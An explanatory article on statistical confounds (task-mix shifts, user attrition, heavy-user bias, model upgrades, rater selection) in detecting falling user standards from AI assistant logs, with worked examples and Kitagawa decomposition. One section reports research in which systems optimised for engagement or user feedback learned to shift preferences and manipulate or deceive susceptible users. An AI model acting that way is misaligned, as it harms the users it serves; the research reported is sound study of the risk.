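# Task-Mix Change and User Attrition as Confounds in Long-Run AI Assistant Data

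## What it means for a user's standards to fall, and what usage logs record

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot, that carries out requests in conversation. The companies that run assistants keep logs of these conversations, and researchers use the logs to study how people's behaviour changes over months or years. One possible change is a fall in users' standards. For example, a person who once sent back a sloppy summary may accept a similar one half a year later. Logs seem useful for detecting this because they cover many people for a long time, but the results can be confounded, meaning that another cause can produce the same change in the data. Lower standards raise the share of answers that users accept, but that share also rises when people bring easier tasks, when unhappy users leave, or when the company installs a better model.

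A user's *standard* is the lowest output quality that the user will accept for a given kind of task. *Standard lowering* is a fall in one user's standard over time while the task and the quality of the output stay the same. If the most demanding users quit, the average standard drops even though nobody has lowered theirs. Similarly, someone who wants every clause right in a tenancy agreement may not mind a clumsy line in a birthday message. If they switch from agreements to birthday messages, they may accept lower-quality output without lowering their standard for either task.

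Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT usage. The newer requests aren't necessarily easier, and on other assistants requests may have become harder. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks on Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024.

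Better prompting is harder to rule out because, like a lowered standard, it is a change within a single user. A person who learns to describe a task well gets better answers and accepts more of them, with no change in standard. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) presents evidence that longer-standing Claude users are more likely to get successful responses, and attributes this to habits and strategies they have developed. But that evidence compares experienced users with newer ones, who may differ in other ways. When Hicke and Tomlinson tracked about 12,000 individual Copilot users over time, task completion rose by only 0 to 2%. Learning on that scale could explain a small rise in acceptance, but it could hardly explain a large one.

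### Where the worry comes from

The idea that a system might benefit from users wanting less comes from research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts to show. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argued that a recommender built to maximise long-run engagement has an incentive to shift preferences "so they are easier to satisfy". In its simulation, a recommender that learned by trial and error to maximise long-run engagement scored 7.49, against 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. Judged by the users' initial preferences, the first scored -0.08 and the second 1.99. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so the results demonstrate a mechanism but don't measure how common it is. *AI Alignment with Changing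 and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) applied the argument to assistants. In its example, Alice asks for help with eating healthily, and an assistant that aims at her future satisfaction learns to soothe her health concerns instead of encouraging better habits. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) then trained language models on simulated user feedback such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned manipulative tactics, and even when only 2% of users were susceptible, they learned to single those users out. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far, and how fast, a system may shift a person's preferences. Studies of simulated users cannot establish whether real users' standards fall.

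### The threshold model

Suppose that each output reaches the user with some perceived quality *q*, and that the user accepts it when *q* exceeds a threshold *c*. The threshold is the user's standard. Quality has no natural unit, so let *q* follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A user with *c* = -0.67 then accepts 75% of outputs and turns down the worst quarter. For any mean μ and standard deviation σ,

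acceptance rate = P(*q* > *c*) = Φ((μ − *c*)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

If the company installs a better model that raises mean quality by 0.5 and the user's threshold stays the same, the distance between mean and threshold grows from 0.67 to 1.17, and acceptance rises from 75% to 88%. If the model stays the same and the threshold falls by 0.5, to -1.17, the distance and acceptance rate change by the same amounts. An analyst who sees acceptance rise from 75% to 88% can calculate how much the distance grew, but can't tell whether quality rose or the threshold fell.

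Other combinations fit just as well. Quality could have risen by 0.8 while the user's threshold rose by 0.3. Or quality could have fallen by 0.2 while the threshold fell by 0.7, which is the most worrying case. The gap is also measured in units of σ, so if the outputs only became more uniform, with σ shrinking from 1 to 0.57, acceptance would reach 88% even though the mean and threshold stayed the same. A flat rate is just as ambiguous, because acceptance would stay at 75% if quality and threshold both fell by 0.5.

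Something close to that last case, in which answer quality and users' standards both rise, happened on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies the same threshold model to these votes, in which a visitor rejects both answers when even the better one falls short. A model drawn from the August 2024 comparisons would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes at the start and 20.6% at the end. In repeated comparisons between the same unchanged models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Visitors had become harder to please, but the overall rate barely rose because the models had improved.

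So the best-documented change in users' standards is the opposite of what the recommender literature predicts. But Arena's visitors came to compare models, and they may not represent people who have relied on a single assistant for a year.

Perceived quality also depends on how closely a person reads. A user who stops checking the citations in a report will notice fewer errors, so *q* rises while *c* stays the same. The user then accepts worse work, much as if *c* had fallen. Strictly, only a fall in *c* is standard lowering, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that votes cannot separate a changed threshold from changed scrutiny. Counting both may be fine for an analyst who cares about missed errors, but not for one who wants to know what users now find good enough.

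The same problem arises without assuming a bell curve. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a parallel result for a user who chooses repeatedly among several options and learns from the outcomes. Suppose this user has a fixed bias and mistakes half of an option's failures for successes. If the option really succeeds half the time, the user will make exactly the choices that an unbiased user would make if it succeeded 75% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two users apart, however long they watch. The theorem concerns choices among options, not ratings of answers, but an analyst of usage logs faces the same problem, because a more lenient user and a better product have the same effect on the acceptance rate. Telling them apart requires other information, such as users' verdicts on outputs of known quality.

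### What a log holds

A log suited to studying users' standards would have one row per conversation, with a user identifier, the time, the kind of task, the model version, and some sign of whether the user accepted the output. Each of the public logs lacks some of this information. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed chatbots, lists the fields in two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of response times, notes that WildChat's users gave no ratings.

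| Field | Arena vote log | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| User identifier | Hashed network address | None | Hashed network address |
| Time | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model | Names of both models | Model name | Exact version |
| Conversation text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rating | Vote on each comparison | None | None |

A hashed address is a network address scrambled into a code that is always the same for that address. It identifies a connection rather than a person, since a whole office may share one address and one person may use several. Before analysing WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 hashed addresses that looked like shared networks, along with the 677,000 conversations linked to them. Companies can identify users more reliably in their own data. Copilot's identifiers, for example, combine account logins with cookies.

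Task labels usually come from a language model that reads each conversation afterwards, and rarely from users. Hicke and Tomlinson had GPT-4o-mini sort conversations into nine purposes and thirty subject areas, and also judge whether the user's task was complete by the end. Even two human annotators agreed about completion on only 62% of a sample, with a kappa of 0.25 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). The completion label seemed to capture how concrete the request was as much as whether the assistant had fulfilled it, and the researchers treat it that way.

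Acceptance also has to be guessed where ratings are missing. *Acceptance rate* is the share of conversations in which the user accepts the output, as shown by a rating, by use of the output, or by the absence of a request to redo it. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) uses a model to label each conversation by whether the user took the output directly, asked for explanation, adapted it, criticised it or rejected it. Direct use includes cases where the user appears to copy the answer and asks nothing further. But the log can look the same whether the user pasted the answer into an email or gave up and closed the window.

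Dissatisfaction is easy to miss even when users express it. *WildFeedback* (2024) used a GPT model to detect satisfaction and dissatisfaction in users' messages, and the model caught only 48.4% of the dissatisfaction that human annotators had marked. An acceptance rate that counts every unflagged conversation as a success will therefore be too high. A constant error would have little effect on a trend, but if users become terser over time, the detector may find fewer signs of dissatisfaction, and acceptance will appear to rise.

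No log records *q* or *c*. Logs also don't usually show what happened to the output after the conversation ended, or why a user stopped coming back.

### Following users over time

A *panel* follows the same users over several periods, instead of drawing a fresh sample in each one. Hicke and Tomlinson built both kinds of dataset from Copilot's records. They randomly sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day to describe the whole population, and used the full histories of 11,905 users to describe individuals. The table below shows the monthly acceptance rates of a small panel of invented users.

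| User | Signed up | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | January | 70% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Ben | January | 50% | 45% | – | – |
| Carla | February | – | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Dev | March | – | – | 75% | 70% |

Ana and Ben belong to the same *cohort*, the users who signed up in one period. *Tenure* is the time since a user signed up, so in April Ana's tenure is three months and Dev's is one. *Attrition* is the departure of users from the data before the study period ends, as happened with Ben. A panel is *balanced* if the analyst keeps only the users present in every period, which here would leave only Ana. Balancing the panel changes the measured trend. The average over all users present rises from 60% in January to 77% in April, while Ana's rate rises from 70% to 75%.

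It can be hard to tell from real logs which users are new and which have left. Copilot's data did not mark a user's first conversation, so Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everyone who appeared in the first three months and treated those who appeared later as new. Departures are even harder to identify. A user who disappears from the logs may have quit because he was dissatisfied, or he may have gone on holiday, cleared his cookies and been logged as a new user when he returned.

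### One participant's remark

A small field study shows how a user might experience falling standards, and how hard such a fall is to identify. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19 adults used PAIR, a companion agent that talks people through everyday emotional events, for 14 days. Their average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, on a seven-point scale. In an interview afterwards, one participant (P8) described "almost identical" replies becoming more acceptable through "a basic kind of natural acceptance towards the AI".

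Taken literally, P8's remark describes a standard that fell while the output stayed the same. But it is one person's recollection of a change in their own attitude, and nobody had shown P8 the same reply on two dates to see whether the verdict differed. The rise in the group's ratings does not corroborate it either, because PAIR kept a memory of earlier sessions and its replies may have improved. Another participant, P12, could not tell whether the model had got better or "I interacted with it better", and P5 had switched from seeking empathy to seeking practical suggestions, which is effectively a different task. The same ambiguity appears in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots in which participants under every condition found the chatbot more competent and useful from session to session.

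Attrition can affect even a short study. In Quan and colleagues' two-week study, five of the 24 people recruited withdrew, so the ratings come from those who stayed. One participant who stayed, P16, told the companion less after repeatedly receiving the same sort of advice.

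## How changes in tasks, users and models imitate or hide falling standards

A published trend in acceptance is usually an average over many users and several kinds of task. For user *i* and task *k*, let *w*ᵢₖ be that pair's share of all conversations in a month, μᵢₖ the mean quality of the outputs, and *c*ᵢₖ the user's standard. If the spread of quality, σ, is the same throughout, the threshold model gives

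average acceptance rate = Σ *w*ᵢₖ × Φ((μᵢₖ − *c*ᵢₖ)/σ),

where the sum runs over every pair of user and task. The average rises if the weights shift towards pairs with high acceptance, if the outputs improve, or if the thresholds fall. Shifting weights and better outputs can therefore imitate standard lowering, and anything that reduces the average can hide it.

*Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) derives two conditions that must both hold for a change in composition to reverse a trend. The mix of groups has to change along with the variable on the horizontal axis, here time, and the groups have to differ in their outcomes. Smaller distortions require the same conditions, so an analyst can rule out a suspected composition effect by showing that either one fails.

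### Easier and harder tasks

Suppose users accept 90% of outputs on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones. If half of conversations are about easy tasks, the average acceptance rate is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75%. If easy tasks then grow to 80% of conversations, the average rises to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. Nobody's standard has changed and the outputs are no better, but an analyst who applied the threshold model to the average alone would infer that standards had fallen by about a third of a standard deviation.

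The opposite shift can hide a real fall in standards. With the 80/20 mix, users accept 84% of outputs on average. If they become more lenient, they might accept 94% of outputs on easy tasks and 68% on hard ones. But if the mix moves back to 50/50 in the same period, the average drops to 81%, even though the acceptance rate has risen for both kinds of task.

"Easy" here means only that acceptance is high, which isn't true of all simple tasks. Among the least active WildChat users, Hicke and Tomlinson's classifier marked 94.4% of text-generation tasks as complete, against 85.8% of simple factual look-ups and 62.4% of requests for help finding a website. A shift from look-ups to writing would therefore raise the completion rate, although writing is more complex. On ChatGPT, requests for information or advice have grown faster than requests to produce something. Chatterji and colleagues, as quoted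 in National Review, add that the former also get better ratings, both from users and from a classifier that estimates satisfaction. That shift would raise average satisfaction even if standards stayed the same.

Tasks can also move out of the log. Anthropic found that coding was moving from its chat product, Claude.ai, to tools that connect to the model through a programming interface. The share of computer and mathematical tasks on Claude.ai fell by 18% between August 2025 and February 2026. If users reject code more often than other answers, the acceptance rate in the chat log will rise, even though the same people may be rejecting just as much code elsewhere.

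### Users who leave and users who arrive

Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, illustrates the effect of departures with Vaupel and Yashin's example of released prisoners. The longer a group of ex-convicts has been free, the lower the rate at which its members return to prison. This could be because people become less inclined to crime as they age, but the same decline appears if some of them never reoffend and the others are always very likely to. The habitual offenders go back to prison, leaving fewer and fewer of them in the group that is still free.

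Dissatisfied users can produce the same illusion by leaving. If the people who reject the most outputs quit first, acceptance among the remaining users rises, as it did when Ben left the small panel of invented users. Departures hide falling standards if the people who leave are unusually lenient. People may also leave for reasons unrelated to satisfaction. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, and Anthropic attributes part of the drop to students being on winter break.

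New users also change the average, as data from Reddit, a large discussion site, illustrate. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2015) analysed 1.17 billion comments posted between October 2007 and December 2014. Average comment length fell from 220 (presumably characters) to 176, which looks as if people were putting in less effort. The researchers then grouped users by the year of their first post.

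| Year of first post | Average length in that year | Average length in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 220 | 246 |
| 2008 | 198 | 229 |
| 2009 | 201 | 217 |
| 2010 | 184 | 204 |
| 2011 | 167 | 183 |
| 2012 | 167 | 172 |
| 2013 | 164 | 165 |
| 2014 | 176 | 176 |
| All users | 220 (in 2007) | 176 |

Every cohort with more than one year of data ended above its starting point, although the 2013 cohort barely rose. The overall average fell because later cohorts wrote shorter comments and were much larger. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend in the combined data disappears or reverses within the individual groups.

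The average within a cohort could rise because some users leave, so Barbosa and colleagues also split cohorts by how long users stayed. Comment length rose within these smaller groups too. People who wrote long comments tended to leave sooner, which lowered the averages, so departures cannot explain the rise.

Active users with longer tenure posted more per month, but this was entirely because less active users had left, not because people became more active as they settled in. When the researchers separated users by how long they lasted, those who left early had posted less from the start. The long-lasting users began at a high level and stayed there or declined slightly. A chart of acceptance against tenure could slope upwards for the same reason if contented users stay longer.

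On Reddit, user departures raised the average number of posts but reduced the average length of comments. Analysts therefore cannot assume that attrition affects different measures in the same direction.

The effect of casual newcomers on an assistant's acceptance rate is similarly hard to guess. They may bring easy requests and accept most answers, which would imitate falling standards, or they may write vague requests and get poor answers. On Claude.ai, a wave of sign-ups around February 2026 brought more casual users. People who had joined within the previous six months brought simpler tasks, yet their conversations were about 5 percentage points less likely to succeed than those of longer-standing users. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrowly defined task. Claude judged success, so this is not quite an acceptance rate, but such newcomers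 would probably lower acceptance and hide a fall in standards.

### Choosing the groups

Simpson's paradox can also affect acceptance rates directly. On Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the asker can accept one answer to a question. In the combined data, the later an answer comes in its writer's session, the more likely the asker is to accept it. Alipourfard and colleagues found the opposite among sessions of equal length, where each successive answer was less likely to be accepted. Most sessions contain only one answer, and those answers have the lowest acceptance rate. They lower the average for first answers but don't count towards the average for later ones, which is therefore higher.

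Splitting the data can also mislead. Alipourfard and colleagues tested 110 pairs of variables on Stack Exchange and found seven in which the trend reversed when the data were split. In one, users who had written more answers were more likely overall to have an answer accepted, but less likely than other users with the same reputation score. Reputation comes partly from having answers accepted. Of two users with equal reputation, the one who needed more answers to earn it has probably been writing worse answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of practice. Sorting assistant users by their total number of conversations carries the same risk, because satisfied people are more likely to come back.

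Lerman proposes a shuffle test to check whether composition is producing a trend. For an assistant, the analyst could randomly reassign each user's accept and reject verdicts among that user's own conversations. This erases any change within a user but preserves the dates when users joined and left. If acceptance still rises in the shuffled data, changes in who is using the assistant, or how much, account for at least part of the trend. To preserve the effect of task mix as well, the analyst would shuffle verdicts only among a user's conversations about the same kind of task.

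### Heavy users and the unit of counting

Frequent users are more likely than occasional ones to appear in a short sample. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 200 users. Half of them visit every day, and each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day sample includes all 100 daily users and about 50 of the others, so about two thirds of the sample are heavy users, although they are only half of the population.

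A user who visits with probability *p* each day appears at least once in *k* days with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A two-day sample would include about 75 of the occasional users and a one-week sample about 99, so in this example the bias soon vanishes. Real websites also have many people who hardly ever visit, and Wang and colleagues show that the bias then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*k*, so doubling the length of the sample only halves it.

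Suppose that the daily users accept 85% of outputs and the others 65%. Average acceptance is then 75% over all 200 people, but about 78% over the people in a one-day sample. A company that replaced monthly samples with daily ones would see acceptance rise by 3 points. If it had always used daily samples and people's habits were stable, the bias would be constant and would not affect the trend. The assumption that heavy users accept more is realistic for at least one assistant, since Hicke and Tomlinson found that the most active Copilot users completed more tasks than the least active, and had done so from early on.

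Wang and colleagues also propose a correction. If an estimate from *k* days, *h*(*k*), equals the true value plus *b*/*k*, then *k* × *h*(*k*) − (*k* − 1) × *h*(*k* − 1) equals the true value, because the *b* terms cancel. To reduce noise, they leave out each day in turn and use the average of the resulting estimates as *h*(*k* − 1). In a simulated 14-day experiment with a true effect of 0.333, this cut the bias from 0.022 to -0.002. When they added a novelty effect, which the method doesn't assume, the bias fell from 0.037 to 0.013. The correction was designed for the effect of a new feature, so an analyst applying it to an acceptance rate would need to check that the bias there also shrinks as 1/*k*.

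Longer samples cannot remove the influence of heavy users if the analyst weights every conversation equally. Over 30 days, with one conversation per visit, the 100 daily users have 3,000 conversations and the others have about 1,500. The daily users account for two thirds of the conversations even though the sample includes nearly everyone, and the average is again about 78%. If the daily users start having two conversations a day, their share grows to 80% and the average rises to 81%, even though nobody has joined, left or changed their standard.

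Weighting by user means calculating each person's acceptance rate and then averaging those rates. In this example, it gives 75% both before and after the heavy users become more active. When Hicke and Tomlinson compare activity levels, they average within each user's day, then over that user's active days, and then over users, so that one busy day has little influence on the result.

Weighting by user is usually better for studying people's standards, while weighting by conversation measures how much of the assistant's output people accept. But under user weighting, someone with a single conversation has an acceptance rate of either 0 or 100% and counts as much as someone with 500. This makes the average noisier and more sensitive to an influx of casual newcomers.

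### Better models and higher expectations

A model upgrade that improves outputs for many users at once can look like a simultaneous fall in their standards. An upgrade can also hide such a fall if the new model is worse at what people ask for or refuses requests that the old model answered.

Upgrades often coincide with other changes. Anthropic's February 2026 sample covers the week the company released Claude Opus 4.6, around the time the new sign-ups were bringing in casual users. People also choose models according to the task. Paying Claude.ai users sent 55% of their computer and mathematical tasks to Opus, the most capable class of model, but only 45% of their educational tasks. A strong model that receives harder work could have a lower acceptance rate than a weaker one.

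As users get used to a better model, they may expect more, and their higher thresholds can cancel the rise in acceptance that the upgrade brought. Rising expectations in some users can also hide falling standards in others. Suppose every user starts with a 75% acceptance rate, then half lower their threshold by 0.5 and the other half raise theirs by 0.5. Acceptance rises to 88% in the first half and falls to 57% in the second, so the overall rate drops to about 72% even though half of the users have lowered their standards.

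Average verdicts can become harsher because the pool of users changes, even if nobody's expectations rise. Chen and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena's early visitors might have been enthusiasts and its later ones sceptics. If only the pool changed, each person's verdicts on the same models should stay the same, whereas if people adapt to better AI, each person should become harsher. Adaptation should also make newcomers harsher from their first vote, because they have already used better AI elsewhere. Harsh newcomers therefore fit both explanations, and the analyst needs repeated verdicts from the same people to distinguish between the explanations.

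### Who bothers to rate

Some studies measure acceptance with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which few users give. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks. They had about 6,300 conversations but rated answers in about 120 (2%).

When so few people rate, a small change in their habits can change the measured satisfaction rate a lot. Suppose 7,500 of 10,000 conversations satisfy the user. If 2% of users in each group leave a rating, there are 150 positive and 50 negative ratings, which gives the correct rate of 75%. If dissatisfied users then lose interest in complaining and only 1% of them leave a rating, the negative ratings drop to 25 and the measured rate rises to 86%, although users are no more satisfied. If satisfied users stop rating instead, the measured rate falls, which can hide falling standards.

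Research on customer ratings suggests this danger is real. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found that ratings of a customer chat service skewed positive, partly because many customers didn't leave a rating. A company can also change who responds by asking for ratings. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) cites research in which requests for reviews drew in customers with moderate experiences and made ratings less extreme.

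Asking for ratings can change their trend as well as their level. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016) compared reviews that customers wrote after an email prompt with reviews that they posted unprompted. The prompted reviews had more four- and five-star ratings, and a product's twentieth prompted review was on average as favourable as its first. The unprompted ratings declined from earlier to later reviews. Self-selection is one likely reason, but people who followed the email link also couldn't see earlier reviews, so those reviews had less opportunity to influence them. If an assistant starts asking for ratings halfway through a study, acceptance may rise only because different people are answering.

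The table below gives the conditions under which each change imitates or hides standard lowering.

| Change | Imitates standard lowering when | Hides standard lowering when |
|---|---|---|
| Migration between tasks | Users bring more tasks with high acceptance | Users bring more tasks with low acceptance |
| Departure of users | Those who leave accept less than those who stay, as dissatisfied users do | Those who leave accept more than those who stay |
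| Heavy users gaining weight | Heavy users accept more than light users | Heavy users accept less than light users |
| Arrival of casual users | Newcomers accept more than existing users | Newcomers accept less than existing users |
| Model upgrade | Outputs improve | Outputs get worse for the tasks users bring |
| Rising expectations after an upgrade | Never by themselves, since they reduce acceptance | Higher standards in some users offset lower standards in others |
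| Change in who rates | Dissatisfied users become less likely to rate, or satisfied users more likely | Satisfied users become less likely to rate, or dissatisfied users more likely |

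## Holding the mix of tasks constant

To remove the effect of a changing task mix, an analyst sorts conversations by kind of task, computes the acceptance rate for each kind in each period, and averages those rates, giving each kind the same weight in every period. Comparing periods within each kind of task is called *stratification*. Averaging the rates with fixed weights is called *standardisation*, which gives the acceptance rate users would have shown if they had kept bringing tasks in the same proportions.

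Suppose that in January half of all conversations are about easy tasks and half are about hard ones. Users accept 90% of outputs on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, so the average is 75%. By December the same users, with the same model, have lowered their standards and accept 96% and 66%. But they also bring harder work, so only 30% of conversations are about easy tasks. The average is 0.3 × 96 + 0.7 × 66 = 75%, the same as in January. Standardised to January's mix, December's rate is 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 66 = 81%, a rise of 6 points.

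The analyst has to decide which mix to hold fixed. In this example the choice makes no difference, because acceptance rose by 6 points on both kinds of task. If it had risen by 2 points on easy tasks and 12 on hard ones, January's mix would give a rise of 7 points and December's a rise of 9. January's mix reflects the work users brought at the start of the period, and December's reflects the work they bring now. A chart covering many months should use a single mix throughout, because changing the weights would let changes in the mix affect the trend again. If acceptance rises for some tasks and falls for others, two reasonable mixes can give opposite trends, and the analyst should then publish the separate rates.

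### Kitagawa's decomposition

Standardisation corrects the trend, while a decomposition also measures how much the mix contributed to it. The sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula for this in 1955, in a paper on comparing rates, such as death rates, between two populations. For each kind of task *k*, let *w*ₖ and *a*ₖ be the share of conversations and the acceptance rate in the first period, and *w*′ₖ and *a*′ₖ the same quantities in the second. Then

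change in average acceptance = Σ (*w*′ₖ − *w*ₖ) × (*a*ₖ + *a*′ₖ)/2 + Σ (*a*′ₖ − *a*ₖ) × (*w*ₖ + *w*′ₖ)/2.

The first sum is the part of the change due to the task mix. It multiplies each task's change in share by the average of its old and new acceptance rates. The second sum is the part due to changes within tasks. It multiplies each task's change in acceptance rate by the average of its old and new shares. The table applies the formula to the example.

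| Task | Share of conversations | Acceptance rate | Part from mix | Part from within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% → 30% | 90% → 96% | -0.2 × 93 = -18.6 | 0.4 × 6 = +2.4 |
| Hard | 50% → 70% | 60% → 66% | +0.2 × 63 = +12.6 | 0.6 × 6 = +3.6 |
| All | 100% | 75% → 75% | -6.0 | +6.0 |

The shift towards hard tasks lowered the average by 6 points, and greater acceptance within tasks raised it by 6. The mix figures for easy and hard tasks should be interpreted only as a total, because one share can grow only if another shrinks.

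Equal percentage-point gains in acceptance rates don't imply equal falls in users' standards. Under the threshold model, with outputs unchanged, a rise from 90% to 96% on easy tasks requires the threshold to fall by 0.47 standard deviations, while a rise from 60% to 66% on harder tasks requires a fall of only 0.16.

Mix and within-group changes also have opposite effects in real data. Kniffka, Schöley and colleagues (2025), in *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021*, used the formula to measure how much the rising age of mothers had affected stillbirth rates. In Latvia the rate fell by 1.22 per 1,000 births. Older mothers have a higher risk, and the change in ages alone would have raised the rate by 0.33, but lower risk at given ages reduced it by 1.55. As a percentage, lower risk at given ages would account for 127% of the fall, which is hard to interpret.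 In the invented example the total change is zero, so there is no percentage to compute. Reporting both parts in points is clearer.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) contains a similar split for an AI assistant, though it compares products instead of dates. On a scale from 1 to 5, users gave the model 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code, a tool for programmers, than in Anthropic's chat products. About a third of the gap came from a different mix of outputs, and the other two thirds or so came from users delegating more when they did the same tasks. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat products and a single human prompt in Claude Code.

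Kitagawa also proposed a three-part version that reports the interaction between mix and rates separately. If acceptance rises by 2 points on easy tasks and 12 on hard ones, with the same shift from 50/50 to 30/70, the average rises by 3 points. The change in mix at the old rates contributes -6, the change in rates at the old mix contributes +7, and the interaction contributes +2 because acceptance rose most in the category that grew. The two-part formula divides the interaction equally, which gives -5 for mix and +8 for rates.

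The formula needs only the shares and rates for each category, so a company can publish these figures and let outsiders check its trend without releasing any conversations. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, point out this advantage for confidential data. They also show that the formula gives the same answer as the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a regression-based method, when the outcome is yes or no, the categories don't overlap, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. An analyst who also wants to adjust for a continuous variable, such as request length, can use the regression version.

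To adjust for several factors at once, such as task, language and type of user, the analyst needs conversation counts for every combination. Kniffka and colleagues had only separate tables for mothers' ages and for multiple births, so they ran two decompositions. Analysts should not add the results of two such decompositions, because if heavy users also bring the coding tasks, for example, the tables by user and by task will both count the same shift. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (1993) gives formulas for any number of factors. It also warns against confusing decomposition with regression. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, yet a change in a population's racial composition may explain little of the change in its poverty rate. Similarly, the kind of task may strongly predict acceptance but contribute little to the trend if the mix has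 hardly changed.

In the invented example, the within-task part is entirely standard lowering, because the model and the users stayed the same. In a real log, it also includes the effects of better outputs, departing users, new users and anything else the task categories don't capture. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* (2026), which uses the same method, notes that its decomposition is arithmetic and does not identify a mechanism.

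### How fast the mix moves

The mix of tasks on Claude.ai changed noticeably within three months. Anthropic found that personal use grew from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Work use barely changed, going from 46% to 45%, according to a chart described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026).

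The effect of such a shift on average acceptance depends on how much the categories differ. If 7% of conversations move from coursework to personal use, and users accept 20 percentage points more of the output in personal conversations, the average rises by 0.07 × 20 = 1.4 points. An analyst who sees acceptance rise by 8 points over the same three months can rule out this shift as the main cause. The same calculation works for any two categories and needs only a rough guess at the gap between them. But changes within "personal use", say from medical questions to sports scores, could raise the average further.

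School holidays explain some of the fall in coursework. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* (2026) relays Anthropic's finding that coursework fell by 5 points in countries where schools were in session and by 12 points where students were on break. If coursework would have fallen by 5 points everywhere without the holidays, the holidays account for about 2 points of the 7-point fall. Comparing the same month in successive years would remove most of this seasonal effect.

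Coding was meanwhile moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code. Adding the two logs together to recover the missing tasks could overcount them, because Claude Code splits a job into many smaller calls, which Anthropic's labeller treats as distinct tasks. A request that counts once in the chat log could count many times in the Claude Code log. Giving the remaining chat conversations about code their old weight doesn't fully solve the problem either, because people may have moved their large projects to Claude Code and kept asking small questions in the chat window. Those small questions would then stand in for the projects.

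Anthropic's June edition shows that the mix of tasks also changes within a week. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, a difference about twice as large as the change from November to February. A 31-day month can contain between eight and ten weekend days, enough variation to move the monthly share of personal use by about 1 percentage point. On 14 April, just before the American tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

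The June figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier series because Anthropic had switched from seven-day samples to continuous sampling, and the new figures combine chat with Cowork, a product for longer tasks. If every day had the same traffic, the June figures would average roughly 39% personal use, below February's 42%, but these changes could account for the entire apparent fall.

### Choosing the categories

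Categories should describe what the user asked for. Anthropic's March report matches conversations to O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and also groups similar requests into clusters. The June edition adds a label for the main output, with more than 30 types. Output labels are useful for studying what people take away but risky for standardising acceptance, because a user who asks for a working app and settles for a snippet of code would probably be counted under snippets. Settling for less would then look like a change of task.

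If the categories are too broad, the mix of easy and hard tasks can change within them. Suppose "coding" covers small bug fixes, where users accept 80% of outputs, and whole apps, where they accept 50%. If bug fixes grow from 50% to 70% of the category, acceptance for coding rises from 65% to 71%, although no user's standard has changed. Standardising by broad category would leave all 6 points of that rise in the within-task part. The analyst can check for this by dividing the categories further. If the within-task part shrinks as the categories get narrower, some of it was a composition effect. The gap in success between long-standing and newer Claude users similarly shrank when Anthropic compared them on the same narrow tasks.

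It also helps to track task difficulty within each category. Anthropic estimates the years of schooling needed to understand a user's messages, and the average on Claude.ai fell from 12.2 to 11.9 between November and February. The estimated time a person would need to do the task without AI fell by about 2 minutes. Both figures are averages over all conversations, so they partly reflect the changing mix. If an analyst computed them separately for each category, a steady fall within a category would suggest that its tasks were getting easier.

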